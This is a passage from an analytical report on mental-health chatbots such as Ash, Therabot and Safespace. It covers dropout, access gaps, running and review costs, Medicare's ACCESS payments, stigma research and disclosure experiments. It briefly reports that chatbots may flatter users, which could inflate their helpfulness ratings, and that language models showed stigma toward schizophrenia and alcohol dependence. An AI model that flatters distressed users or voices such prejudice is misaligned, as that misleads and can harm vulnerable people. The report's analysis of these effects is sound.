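Wanting a fast answer and being unable to get an appointment seem to be largely separate motives. More than three times as many users cited speed as cited the lack of a provider or appointment. Many of those who wanted speed may have used the chatbot in place of a web search, with no plans to see anyone that week. But among users under 30, 38% gave the lack of a provider or appointment as a major reason, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. A shortage of care therefore seems to be an important part of the appeal for young adults.

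### Dropout

A chatbot that is always available helps only the people who keep using it. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa, 2026) reports that as many as 96% of users may abandon a digital programme that has no human guidance. That estimate comes from a 2019 analysis of mental-health apps, before generative chatbots existed. Bockting and colleagues think generative chatbots hold people's attention better because they respond to emotional cues and individual needs.

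The Swiss students' use of Safespace gives some reason for doubt. Counsellors offered the chatbot to 100 students. Of these, 47 accepted, 42 completed the first survey, and 20 used it enough for the researchers to analyse. So four in five did not become even occasional users, although the app was free and a counsellor had recommended it. Before starting, 64% of the 42 expected the chatbot to be helpful.

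Students most often complained that installation took several steps and that the app had bugs. Two preferred human contact, and two had forgotten about the app. Three asked for push notifications. A finished commercial product would avoid the worst technical problems, but forgetting is likely to remain a problem for any service without appointments.

Human services also lose many people. NHS Talking Therapies received 1.81 million referrals in 2025–26, while 1.17 million started treatment and 674,683 completed a course. These totals do not come from tracking one group of people, but they amount to roughly 37 completed courses for every 100 referrals. A fair comparison between a chatbot and a clinic should count the people who drop out while waiting for the clinic.

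Stopping is also not always a failure. Someone who opens an app on three bad nights and then feels better counts as a dropout, just like someone who found it useless. Both look the same in usage logs, so researchers have to ask users how they are after they stop. This is difficult, and only six of the Swiss students completed the final survey.

### Who is left out

Slingshot AI has advertised Ash as support for "anyone with a phone". In practice, users need a fairly recent smartphone with a data connection, because the language model usually runs on the company's servers. Text needs little bandwidth, so a slow connection may be enough. However, most people in low-income countries still have no connection and cannot use Ash.

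Older adults use chatbots least. In KFF's poll, 8% of people aged 50 and over had used AI for their mental health, compared with 28% of those under 30. Unfamiliarity with the technology is one plausible reason. But SAMHSA's survey also showed that older people are much less likely to think they need treatment, and easier access to help would make little difference to people who see no need for it.

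Chatbots could save the most time for people who do not speak the majority language. In City and Hackney the longest wait for an assessment was nine weeks longer with an interpreter than without one, and a chatbot that writes in the patient's language needs no interpreter. But most language models are trained mainly on English text, and a crisis detector that works well in English may miss an indirect remark about suicide in Bengali or Turkish. Developers would have to test each language separately to offer the same protection in all of them.

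Typing is another obstacle for people who have difficulty reading or writing. Voice would help them, but students seldom used Safespace's speech functions. University counsellors suggested that students wanted to use the chatbot in private, in places where they could not speak aloud. A person who shares a bedroom also cannot easily speak aloud at 2 a.m., when a chatbot has the clearest advantage over a clinic.

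## Cost: what a chatbot saves and who pays

Cost was the second most common reason untreated Americans gave SAMHSA for going without care they thought they needed. A chatbot is almost always cheaper than a therapist for the user. It is less clear whether it is also cheap to provide, because someone has to pay for the computing, for clinicians to check the conversations, and for studies of whether the product works.

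### What therapy costs

American therapists in private practice charge self-paying clients an average of $143.26 a session, according to *Insurance acceptance and cash pay rates for psychotherapy in the US* (Zhu, Huntington and colleagues, 2024). The study used the listings of 175,083 therapists, collected from a large online directory in late 2023. The true average is probably higher, since more than a third of the listings gave no price and therapists with full schedules have little reason to advertise. About a third of the therapists accepted no insurance.

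Clients whose therapist accepts their insurance may pay only $0 to $30 a session, according to *Paying for therapy*, a guide from the therapy company Grow Therapy. But many American plans have a deductible, an amount patients must spend each year before the insurer pays. Until they reach it, patients may owe the full rate their insurer has negotiated. The median negotiated rate for a 45-minute session at a hospital is $170, and a tenth of the rates are above $399, according to *Commercial Price Variation for 11 Outpatient-Based Psychiatric Services* (King, Skydel and colleagues, 2026).

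More than half of the therapists in the directory of the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP) advertise fees of £40 to £60 a session. TherapyRoute's *How Much Does Therapy Cost in the UK in 2026?* gives a range of £30 to £225 for a sample of 650 listings.

The length of a course varies too. American adults with commercial insurance averaged 9.4 visits in 2017, close to the NHS average of 8.6 sessions. Grow Therapy suggests 15 to 20 sessions for recovery, although it has a financial interest in longer courses.

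| Client | One session | Ten sessions | Twenty sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, paying alone | $143 | $1,433 | $2,865 |
| US, insured, therapist in the plan | $0–$30 | $0–$300 | $0–$600 |
| UK, private | £40–£60 | £400–£600 | £800–£1,200 |
| England, NHS Talking Therapies | Free | Free | Free |

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have free versions. In 2025 the standard paid plan for each was about $20 a month in the United States, so a year cost less than two average-priced sessions with a private therapist. Institutions pay for some purpose-built chatbots. Woebot Labs offered its app free, but people needed an access code from an employer, a health-care provider or another partner.

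### A month of messages

The price of running a chatbot depends on how much text its model reads and writes. On average, people in the Therabot trial used the chatbot on 24 days, for 6.18 hours in all, according to Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health.

Suppose a user sends 260 messages in a month, the average in that trial, in 26 conversations of ten messages each. Each message is 50 tokens long, or just under 40 words, and each reply is 150 tokens. The developer's instructions add another 1,000 tokens, which are sent to the model with every message. Over the month, the user writes 13,000 tokens and the model writes 39,000.

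The model reads far more than that, because earlier text is sent to it again with each new message. If the program sends the whole month's conversation each time, the model reads 1,000 + 200 × (n − 1) + 50 tokens for message n, or 7,007,000 tokens over 260 messages. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model, at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Sol. The month costs 7.007 × $2 for reading plus 0.039 × $10 for writing, a total of $14.40.

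Developers commonly reduce this cost in two ways. One is caching, in which the provider stores recently processed text for a few minutes and charges much less to reread it. Sonnet 5.5 costs $2.50 per million tokens to store text for five minutes and $0.10 per million to reread it. The other is to send only the current conversation and a page of notes on the earlier ones, as Ash does with its summaries.

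| What the model receives with each message | Tokens read in the month | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole month's conversation | 7.0 million | $14.40 |
| The same, with caching and replies within five minutes | 7.0 million | $2.83 |
| The current conversation and 500 tokens of notes | 0.7 million | $1.98 |

The last figure includes the cost of writing the notes. With the same design, the month would cost about 10 cents on Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, and $7.90 on Fable 5.2, its most capable general model. Models that reason at length before they answer cost more, because providers charge for the reasoning text too. Voice also costs more. OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for live voice sessions, so 6.18 hours would cost $18.54 before the charge for the model behind the voice.

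At $1.98 a month, the price of a single session with an American private therapist would cover about six years of text conversations.

### Costs beyond the model

The largest missing cost is probably human review. Suppose that detectors flag about 1% of conversations for clinicians to read, as in the Ash pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model* reports that Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans, pays a doctor about $30 to review one update on a patient in its new ACCESS programme. A user with 26 conversations a month has 312 a year, of which about 3.1 would be flagged. At Medicare's rate, a rough guide to the price, reviewing them would cost $94 a year, four times the cost of the model.

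Reading every message and reply, as staff did in the Therabot trial, would cost far more. In the example, a month of messages and replies is about 39,000 words, which would take 2.6 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If an hour of a clinician's time costs as much as a therapy session, that is about $370 per user per month.

Other costs are mostly fixed, so their cost per user falls as the number of users grows. The estimated 100,000 hours of work on Therabot would cost $5 million at an assumed $50 an hour. The table spreads this over five years and uses invented round figures for the rest: $10 million for trials and regulatory approval, also spread over five years; $10 per user for liability insurance; and one support worker with a salary of $80,000 for every 5,000 users.

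| Cost per user per year | 10,000 users | 1 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Model | $24 | $24 |
| Review of flagged conversations | $94 | $94 |
| Development | $100 | $1 |
| Trials and approval | $200 | $2 |
| Liability insurance | $10 | $10 |
| Support | $16 | $16 |
| **Total** | **$444** | **$147** |

With these assumptions, a small company spends most of its money on development and evidence, while a large one spends most of it on review. Most users probably use a chatbot less than the people in the Therabot trial, who received daily prompts for four weeks, and so cost less. Even the higher total is less than a third of the price of ten private sessions, but it is about 19 times the cost of the model alone.

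Woebot's app shut down on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, attributed the closure to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements (Aguilar, 2025, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*). She also argued that AI was moving faster than the FDA could regulate it (STAT, 2025, *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down*). This matters for the table because approval may not be a one-time expense. If a company's evidence applies to one version of its product and a better model appears a year later, it may have to pay for some of that evidence again. Darcy's is one account, and a founder may find it easier to blame a regulator than weak sales. *Woebot Shut Down?* (Drut, 2026) puts the number of users at 1.5 million, though Drut runs a rival company and the figure may include everyone who ever signed up. Even that many users would not help to cover fixed costs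 unless somebody paid for them.

Some companies may also find the risk too great at any price. *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (Behavioral Health Business, 2025) reports that Yara AI, a start-up that trained its chatbot on mental-health material, closed in 2025 because its co-founder Joe Braidwood concluded that AI was dangerous for people in crisis.

### Medicare's ACCESS payments

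In July 2026 Medicare began a ten-year test, called ACCESS, of a different way to pay for technology-supported care for several chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety. Medicare normally pays for each service, such as a 45-minute session. Under ACCESS it pays an organisation a fixed amount per patient per year and lets the organisation decide how to deliver the care, whether by app, video or in person. Each organisation must be a Medicare provider and have a physician as medical director, so a chatbot company cannot simply enrol its software.

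For depression and anxiety, the organisation can receive up to $180 in a patient's first year and $90 in a follow-on year, according to *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare. Medicare pays 80% of this and the patient 20%, although organisations may waive the patient's share. Medicare's 2026 rate for 45 minutes with a psychologist is $113.90, according to TheraThink's *PsyD / PhD Therapy Reimbursement Rates by CPT Code [2026]*, so $180 buys about one and a half sessions.

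Medicare pays no more than half of its share during the year and holds back the rest until the results are known. A patient who starts at 10 or higher on the PHQ-9 has to improve by at least 5 points, and one who starts at 10 or higher on the GAD-7 by at least 4. Patients who start below 10 on either questionnaire have to finish below 10 on it. An organisation receives full payment if at least 50% of its patients meet every target. Patients who drop out of contact count as failures, which gives the organisation a reason to keep people engaged.

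If fewer than half of patients meet their targets, Medicare cuts the payment by 1 − (success rate ÷ 50%), up to 50%, according to HFMA's *CMS Innovation Center Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model*, a summary by an association of health-care finance managers. For 100 first-year patients, Medicare's full share is $14,400. If 30 meet their targets, the cut is 1 − 30/50 = 40%, and Medicare pays $8,640.

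These rules reward improvement regardless of its cause. Psychiatric News reports that people on the waiting list in the Therabot trial improved by 2.63 points on the PHQ-9 without treatment, so some ACCESS patients will reach the 5-point target unaided. An organisation can also report a patient's final scores up to 180 days before the year ends, and the result still counts as a success if the patient later relapses.

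Companies disagree about whether the payments are high enough. A strategy executive at Sagent Behavioral Health, a Minnesota provider, said in Becker's Behavioral Health's *‘The economics just don’t work’* that she had welcomed the programme until she saw the rates. Omada Health, a large digital-health company, stayed out because it judged the payments would not cover the cost of good care. Others in Fierce Healthcare's report defended the low rates, arguing that they force organisations to use software. The table of costs suggests why both sides could be right. A provider with a million heavy users, each costing $147, would make money in the first year, when the payment is $180, and lose money in the second, when it is $90. A provider with 10,000 heavy users would lose money in both years.

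### Cost-effectiveness

A cheap treatment is a good use of money only if it works. Health economists compare two options by dividing the extra cost of one by its extra benefit:

(cost of A − cost of B) ÷ (benefit of A − benefit of B)

Researchers can measure the benefit in points on a questionnaire or, for comparisons across diseases, in quality-adjusted life years, where one year of full health counts as 1.

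Depression scores in the Therabot group fell by 6.13 points in four weeks, 3.5 points more than in the waiting-list group. If the chatbot costs $10 for the month ($2 for the model and $8 for review of flagged conversations), each extra point of improvement costs about $3. But staff in the trial monitored every message, which brings the cost to $372 a month, or about $106 per extra point. We can't tell from the trial whether the benefit would persist if staff reviewed only flagged conversations.

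The answer also depends on the alternative. Suppose, for illustration, that ten private sessions costing $1,433 reduce scores by 5 points more than a waiting list does. Compared with nothing, therapy then costs $287 per point. Compared with the $10 chatbot and its 3.5-point reduction, therapy costs ($1,433 − $10) ÷ (5 − 3.5) = $949 for each additional point. An insurer might refuse to pay that for a person with mild symptoms. For a severely depressed person, the extra 1.5 points might be well worth the money. Trial averages would also hide the patients whom the chatbot does not help.

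Some people who try to enrol in ACCESS may be randomly assigned to a control group that keeps ordinary Medicare services, according to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*. This will let CMS estimate whether the programme saves money. CMS may learn little about chatbots in particular, since the participating organisations use many kinds of technology and staff.

### People who use AI because of money

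Gallup and the non-profit group West Health surveyed more than 5,500 American adults between October and December 2025. Among those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 27% said that one reason was not wanting to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% said they could not pay for one (West Health, 2026). The survey covered physical as well as mental health and asked about doctors, so the shares for therapy may differ.

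Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 32% of recent users in households with incomes under $24,000 gave inability to pay as a reason, compared with 2% in households with incomes of $180,000 or more. Most people who used AI did so alongside doctor visits, with 59% doing research before a visit and 56% after one.

However, 14% of recent users said that AI information had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past month. Gallup projects this to 14 million adults. That is hard to reconcile with West Health's estimate that 66 million have ever used AI for health information, since 14% of 66 million is about 9 million. The survey also did not establish whether the skipped visits were necessary.

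### A second tier for the poor

Critics worry that chatbots will create a system in which people with money see a therapist and everyone else talks to software. The United States already has something like this. Nearly half of psychiatrists do not accept insurance, according to *Who Gets Mental Health Care?*, which traces the problem back decades. In 1956, an article in a psychiatric journal observed that private psychiatrists could not afford to work for what the average patient could pay. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, pays an average of $82.77 a session. In Pennsylvania it pays $39.00, while private clients pay $146.88, so a therapist there gives up more than $100 for each session with a Medicaid patient.

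A chatbot that works benefits someone whom no therapist will take. It may also benefit a public insurer's patients as a group. With $1 million, an insurer could buy ten therapy sessions each for about 1,200 people at the average Medicaid rate, or a year of a chatbot for about 6,800 people at $147 each. The chatbot would produce more total improvement if it helped each user at least 18% as much as therapy did.

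The objection to this calculation is that it treats the budget as fixed. Medicaid could pay therapists more, but it may feel less pressure to do so once it can point to a chatbot as an alternative. Patients with the most serious illnesses would lose the most, because they are the most likely to need a human therapist. Users who have no therapist may also have no one to notice if a chatbot gives them bad advice.

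The effect on patients depends largely on what the payer does with its existing services. An insurer that adds a chatbot and keeps its therapists gives poor patients another option. One that makes them try the chatbot for three months before it will pay for a therapist delays their access to therapy, even if the chatbot helps some of them. ACCESS falls between the two. Its patients can still see other Medicare providers, but Medicare can pay an organisation less if its patients go elsewhere for certain services, including a psychiatric evaluation. An organisation may therefore lose money by referring a patient to a psychiatrist, even when the patient needs more than its software can offer.

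## Stigma and fear of being judged

Some people have the money and time for therapy but avoid it because they are ashamed or afraid of what others would think. Brocki and colleagues claimed that Serena removes most of this fear but did not test the claim. Other researchers have tested parts of it by measuring how much stigma deters people from seeking help and by comparing what people will tell a program with what they will tell a person.

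### Public stigma, self-stigma and fear of disclosure

*Barriers and facilitators of help-seeking among unemployed persons with mental health problems* gives the belief that "all people with mental illness are dangerous" as an example of public stigma. With self-stigma, people apply the belief to themselves: "I have a mental illness, so I must be dangerous." Fear of disclosure is a reluctance to let particular people know about one's illness, and a person can have it without believing any stereotype. A teacher may regard depression as an ordinary illness and still not want her head teacher to know she has it.

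Comments that Stamatis and colleagues collected from users of Ash illustrate the difference between fear of disclosure and self-stigma. Two users feared disclosure. One had quit therapy when she was younger because she saw her former brother-in-law as she left an appointment, and the other would not discuss frustrations at work with a therapist whom the employer had hired. A third user was embarrassed because "guys should have it together", which is closer to self-stigma.

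A chatbot is most likely to help with fear of disclosure. Users do not risk meeting a relative in a waiting room, and there is no counsellor whose face might show disapproval. A chatbot does not change what neighbours think of people who seek help, but they are less likely to find out. Self-stigma may be harder to escape, because someone who believes that needing help is weak can still believe this when using a chatbot.

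### How much stigma deters people

*What is the impact of mental health-related stigma on help-seeking?* (Clement et al., 2015) reviewed 144 studies with 90,189 participants. Stigma was associated with less help-seeking, with a small to moderate median effect (d = −0.27). It ranked fourth among the barriers that people reported, most commonly as worry about disclosure. Stigma deterred young people, men, ethnic minorities, soldiers and health workers more than others. The search for studies ended in 2011, long before generative chatbots became available.

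Many such studies ask whether people *would* seek help, but saying so is easier than doing it. *Association between mental health-related stigma and active help-seeking* (Schnyder, Panczak and colleagues, 2017) therefore included only studies of whether people had gone to a professional. It pooled 27 studies of the general population, with 31,677 participants, and reported odds ratios. A ratio below 1 means that people who held the attitude more strongly were less likely to have sought help.

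| Attitude | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Negative view of seeking help | 0.80 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Prejudice against people with mental illness | 0.82 | 0.69–0.98 |
| Self-stigma | 0.88 | 0.76–1.03 |
| Belief that the public is prejudiced | 0.97 | 0.93–1.02 |

Suppose that 30% of people with a positive view of seeking help go to a professional, which is odds of 0.43. Multiplying by 0.80 gives odds of 0.34 for people with a negative view, or about 26%. A negative view would therefore keep away about four people in every hundred. This is only a rough illustration, because the studies measured attitudes on different scales.

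The top row is also the weakest evidence about stigma, since a negative view of seeking help can include doubt that treatment works. Most surprisingly, in the last row, people who thought the public was prejudiced went for help about as often as people who did not. Many people may see prejudice without letting it stop them from seeking help. In *Mental illness stigma and its impact on help-seeking behavior*, a survey of 1,085 people in eastern Saudi Arabia, 71.1% said stigma in their community prevented them from seeking help, but only 25.5% said they had avoided seeking it for fear of judgement.

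The result for self-stigma is less certain. Most of the studies that measured it asked a single question about embarrassment, which may miss much of it. All but one of the 27 studies also came from Western societies. In *Effects of stigma on help-seeking behavior in mental health*, a study of a district in Ghana, people with internalised shame had 47% lower odds of seeking help. *Access and barriers to reproductive mental health services* reports no detectable link between self-stigma and how long people took to seek therapy, but its sample was much smaller and self-stigma was low overall.

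Surveys that ask people for their reasons usually rank stigma below the wish to cope alone. In a representative German survey, *Help-Seeking Behavior and Treatment Barriers in Anxiety Disorders*, 18.4% of people with an anxiety disorder had wanted to deal with the problem alone, while 6.7% had feared what others would think. *Barriers to accessing psychotherapeutic care among young adults* has ratings from 1,301 young adults with an unmet need for care, on a scale from 1 (not at all applicable) to 6 (very applicable):

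| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| My problems were not severe enough | 4.51 |
| I had to deal with my problems on my own | 4.38 |
| I was ashamed of my problems | 3.22 |
| I did not find a therapist | 2.70 |
| Others would think poorly of me | 2.44 |

Shame rated well above fear of other people's opinions. The questionnaire counts "I had to deal with my problems on my own" as internalised stigma, whereas SAMHSA lists a similar answer as a separate reason. If some people who want to cope alone are in fact ashamed to ask for help, the usual surveys understate stigma. Schnyder and colleagues cite studies that link stigma with a stronger wish to cope alone and a weaker sense of needing help.

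Stigma therefore seems to be a modest deterrent for the average person in a rich country but a strong one for some groups. A chatbot that removed stigma entirely would probably still attract fewer people than one that appealed to people who want to cope alone.

### Who people think is listening

The usual explanation for why a chatbot might reduce fear is that people speak more freely when they believe no human is judging them. Decades before generative chatbots, researchers found that people reveal more on a computer form than in an interview, especially about illegal or shameful things. In one survey method, an interviewer asks the questions aloud, and the respondent writes the answers on a sheet and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, although they know someone will eventually open the envelope.

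An experiment at the University of Southern California separated the belief that someone is watching from the other differences between a person and a machine. Gale Lucas and colleagues published it in a psychology journal in 2014, and *It's Only a Computer*, a conference paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, reported it the same year. The researchers recruited 239 adults through Craigslist. Each participant talked aloud with a virtual interviewer, an animated woman who nodded, expressed sympathy and asked questions such as how easy it was to get a good night's sleep.

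The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer. They told the others that a colleague in another room controlled it and could see and hear them. In both groups, a computer controlled the interviewer in some sessions and a hidden person controlled it in others. The researchers could therefore compare the effect of what participants believed with the effect of what actually controlled the interviewer.

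Participants who thought they were talking to a computer reported less fear of negative evaluation on a questionnaire than those who thought a person was in control (16.54 against 18.61). They also made less effort to appear in a good light (56.29 against 59.76). Whether a person was really in control made no significant difference to either score. One participant who had heard about the colleague said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

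In their summary, Gratch and colleagues report an effect on fear of d = 0.75, but their averages and standard errors imply about 0.4. They analysed only 154 participants after dropping many others, including those who did not believe what they had been told about the interviewer. People who doubt such a story may differ from people who accept it, so the two groups were no longer strictly random.

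The conference paper relies on questionnaires, which measure how willing people felt to talk, not what they said. According to USC's account, the journal article goes further and reports that people were more honest about their symptoms when they thought no human observer was involved. However, neither version compared a computer with a therapist. The alternative was an unseen stranger who watched through a screen and chose pre-recorded lines, which many people would find more unnerving than a counsellor they had met.

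*Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) tested a virtual interviewer with American soldiers. After a deployment, soldiers fill in a health form that goes into their military record, and they worry that they could lose a posting or a security clearance if they admit to symptoms. The study included 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had returned from a year in Afghanistan, 24 of whom could be analysed. Each answered three questions about post-traumatic stress on the official form, on an anonymous version, and in conversation with the virtual interviewer.

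The soldiers reported more symptoms to the interviewer than on either form. Anonymity alone cannot explain why they reported more to the interviewer than on the anonymous form, so Lucas and colleagues credit the rapport it built through sympathetic remarks and follow-up questions. But the interview always came after the anonymous form, which may have reminded soldiers of symptoms they then reported in the interview. The researchers also reworded the questions slightly for the interview. In a second, larger group of soldiers and veterans, the difference only approached statistical significance.

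### Experiments with newer chatbots

Unlike the virtual interviewer of 2014, which asked set questions, a generative chatbot can discuss any topic, and people now have opinions about AI companies that they did not have then. Recent experiments have had more mixed results.

Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, expected a chatbot to make people more open but found the reverse. They asked 373 online participants to imagine a mental-health consultation and gave them all the same conversation, which ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Participants then rated their willingness to disclose private information, which averaged 4.78 for a doctor in person, 4.23 for a doctor who wrote through a computer, and 3.85 for a chatbot. The difference between the chatbot and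 the in-person doctor was medium-sized (d = 0.59). Participants also did not feel significantly less inhibited with the chatbot.

Two features of the design limit what this result shows. Participants who read messages from the online doctor mostly thought they had chatted with a machine (they rated their agreement at 5.12 out of 7), so that group was a poor test of how people respond to a human doctor online. The symptom was also hearing voices, which many people would want a doctor to know about because a doctor can help. A person might still prefer to tell a chatbot about a humiliating habit or an affair.

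In *Tapping into Key Drivers*, 216 people read hypothetical scenarios about giving health information to ChatGPT and said they would be less likely to share it when it was more revealing. Actual disclosure seems to follow a different pattern. *Actual Self-disclosure to Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) found that privacy worries could reduce disclosure, but less so when the information was highly sensitive, so people may share painful things despite their doubts. Trust in a chatbot did not necessarily lead people to share more.

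Experiments with live conversations do not clearly favour chatbots. The researcher Guy Laban told PsyPost, in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, that in earlier work people tended to disclose more to a human than to a robot or chatbot at a first meeting. In the newer study, people disclosed more to a chatbot when its label led them to believe it was human. *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*, a study of people who use the mental-health chatbot Clare, cites an experiment in which people rated their disclosures to a chatbot and to a human as equally intimate, but feared judgement less with the chatbot and trusted the human more. These two effects may cancel out for the average person but still leave a large benefit for someone who is very afraid of judgement.

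Interviews with people who have mental disorders suggest that some find it easier to confide in a chatbot than in a clinician. Several participants in *A Conditional Companion* (2026) told language models things that they kept from clinicians. One said that typing out a thought sometimes felt stupid, but that it did not matter because "it's just AI". Young people in *Designing Chatbots to Treat Depression in Youth* often expected to feel less anxious with a chatbot than with a therapist, especially on sensitive subjects. These accounts come from people who already use chatbots or agreed to discuss them, so they do not show how common the experience is.

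A chatbot's design may also affect how easily people confide in it. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), a chatbot that presented itself as a stranger made emotional disclosure easier, while one that acted like an old acquaintance could feel intrusive. Developers have mostly moved towards familiarity. Ash and Therabot retain information between conversations, which makes their replies more relevant but may remove some of the ease of talking to a stranger.

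### The survey of Ash users

Stamatis and colleagues asked whether people with different barriers to therapy found Ash more or less useful. They emailed Ash users between September 2024 and January 2026 and offered them entry to a $500 lottery. Of the 1,261 people who completed the survey, 395 wrote something about therapy that the researchers could classify. Two of the researchers work for Ash's maker, and a third received research funding from it.

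Users rated how much they thought Ash could help with their mental health, averaging 3.95 on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers estimated how this rating changed with each barrier, compared ratings of Ash with past therapy, and counted how often people used the app.

| Barrier mentioned | Rating of Ash (1–5) | Ash compared with past therapy (1–5) | Number of sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shame or stigma | +0.45 | +0.75 | 20% fewer (not significant) |
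| Access | +0.31 | +0.51 | 64% more |
| Cost | +0.13 (not significant) | +0.15 (not significant) | 70% more |

Users who mentioned shame rated Ash more highly, but there is no sign that they used it more. Those who mentioned cost or access used it much more. People with no affordable alternative may return to the app out of need, whereas people who are ashamed may value it for a few conversations that would be hard to have elsewhere. Ash was free during the study, which may be why cost had little to do with ratings. None of the three barriers explains much of the variation between users. Shame, the best predictor of the three, accounts for about 3% of the variation in ratings.

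Among users who had seen a mental-health professional, those who mentioned shame rated Ash 0.62 points higher than those who did not. Among users who had never seen one, the difference was 0.03. This comparison matters most for the case for chatbots, because if they were especially valuable to people whom stigma had kept out of therapy altogether, the larger difference should have been in the second group.

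However, only 25 of the people in the comparison had both avoided therapy and mentioned shame. In the main model, the effect of shame for people without therapy experience could be anywhere from −0.37 to +0.47, a range that includes the average effect for all users.

The survey also asked the two groups different questions. It asked people who had never seen a professional why they hadn't, and asked the others for any further thoughts about their experience with professionals. A user who mentions judgement in reply to the second question may be describing a bad therapist, and someone who has had a bad therapist is likely to prefer Ash. The 0.62 could therefore reflect disappointment with therapy as much as shame. Some comments fit this explanation, including complaints about therapists who were dismissive or who spent video sessions on their phones.

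The survey does support the narrower claim that some people who have been to therapy still find it hard to be open there and regard Ash as useful. That is a real benefit, but stigma and fear of being judged had not stopped these people from going to therapy.

A survey of a chatbot's users cannot show how many people it reaches who would otherwise avoid therapy. Suppose that 1,000 people in a city avoid therapy because they are ashamed. Whether 50 or 500 of them tried a chatbot, a survey of its users would give the same percentages if the number of other users grew in the same proportion. The survey would also miss people who were too ashamed to open the app. To measure reach, researchers would have to offer a chatbot to a random half of a group of untreated people, then count how many in each half talked to anyone, whether a person or a chatbot.

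### Young people who tell nobody

*Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), a survey by the American research organisation RAND, avoids part of this problem because it sampled young people in general. It covered 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of these, 19.2% had used a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Nearly the same share, 19.8%, had received professional counselling.

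Among people who used chatbots for mental-health advice, 63% had told nobody about it. They make up about 12% of everyone in the age group, or about 5 million people based on RAND's estimate of the total number of users. About 43% of users sought such advice at least monthly, and 92% found it somewhat or very helpful. The researchers warn that the 92% figure may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter users.

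Young people who had spoken to a doctor about their mental health in the previous six months were more likely to use chatbots than those who had not, so the users are not mainly people who avoid professionals. Many of them probably have a doctor who does not know they use a chatbot.

The 63% may have explanations other than shame. People do not usually mention that they have looked something up, and the survey measured what they had told others but did not establish why. Comparing this figure with how many young people mention using a diary, a web search or an online forum would help to show whether chatbots are unusual.

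The privacy that makes it easier to talk to a chatbot also makes it harder for other people to help. A 15-year-old who asks a chatbot how to stop worrying about an exam loses nothing by keeping it to herself. But if she writes every night about eating less and less, nobody at home or school learns of it from her, and the chatbot cannot see whether she eats her dinner. Jonathan Cantor, one of the RAND researchers, recommends that adults ask young people about these tools. A question that sounds like a reprimand would probably make them hide their use more.

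Human counselling has the same trade-off, as young clients often want confidentiality from their parents. But a counsellor who keeps a secret can still decide that a danger is serious enough to tell someone, whereas a chatbot with no link to a person leaves that decision entirely to the user.

### Privacy from whom?

Some Ash users said that they preferred a chatbot because it was anonymous. No one sees the user's face, but someone could still identify the user. Stamatis and colleagues matched survey answers to records of app use through users' email addresses, which they could do only because the company held both. They removed identifying details before the analysis.

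A person who stops worrying about a therapist's opinion may therefore start worrying about who has the record. The soldiers in the 2017 study worried less that someone would think badly of them than that an institution would use their answers against them. A worker who gets a chatbot through an employer's benefits scheme could have the same worry, even if the employer never sees the conversations.

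Alsaad and colleagues suggest that worries like these may explain why people in their experiment were less willing to confide in a chatbot. But the young people in the depression study seldom raised the subject, and saw chatbots as more private than therapists. It is unclear whether they had considered and accepted the risks or had assumed that the conversations were safe. Brocki and colleagues protected Serena's users by encrypting the data they gave it and letting them choose which data to share.

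Gratch and colleagues found that people relax when they believe that no human is watching, but humans monitor the more careful systems for safety. Staff read all the messages in the Therabot trial, and clinicians reviewed the conversations that Ash's detectors flagged. Some users may hold back what a clinician would need to know if the developer tells them about this monitoring, but if the developer hides it, they confide under a false impression, as some participants did in the 2014 experiment when a person secretly operated the interviewer.

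People answered more honestly with the sealed envelope even though they knew someone would read their answers later, which suggests that much of the dishonesty comes from feeling judged in the moment. A possible compromise is to tell users that a clinician may review a conversation if the software detects danger, which might reduce openness less than live monitoring. Developers could test this by showing different notices to different users and comparing what they disclose.

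### When the chatbot is prejudiced

The argument from stigma depends on the assumption that a program does not judge. A language model feels no contempt, but it has learned from text by people who do, and it can reproduce their prejudices. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. They gave models short descriptions of people with different conditions and asked questions used to measure public stigma, such as how willing one would be to work closely with the person. The answers showed more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression, and newer and larger models also showed stigma.

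Developers have since replaced those models, so the results may not hold for the chatbots people use now. Answering a questionnaire also differs from replying to someone in distress, and a model that gives a prejudiced answer about a stranger might still respond kindly to a user with the same diagnosis. But the pattern is worrying because it follows human prejudice. People with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence face more judgement than most, and a careless reply could do them more harm. A stigmatising reply may be worse than the same remark from a stranger for someone who turned to a chatbot to avoid being looked down on.

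### What a human listener adds

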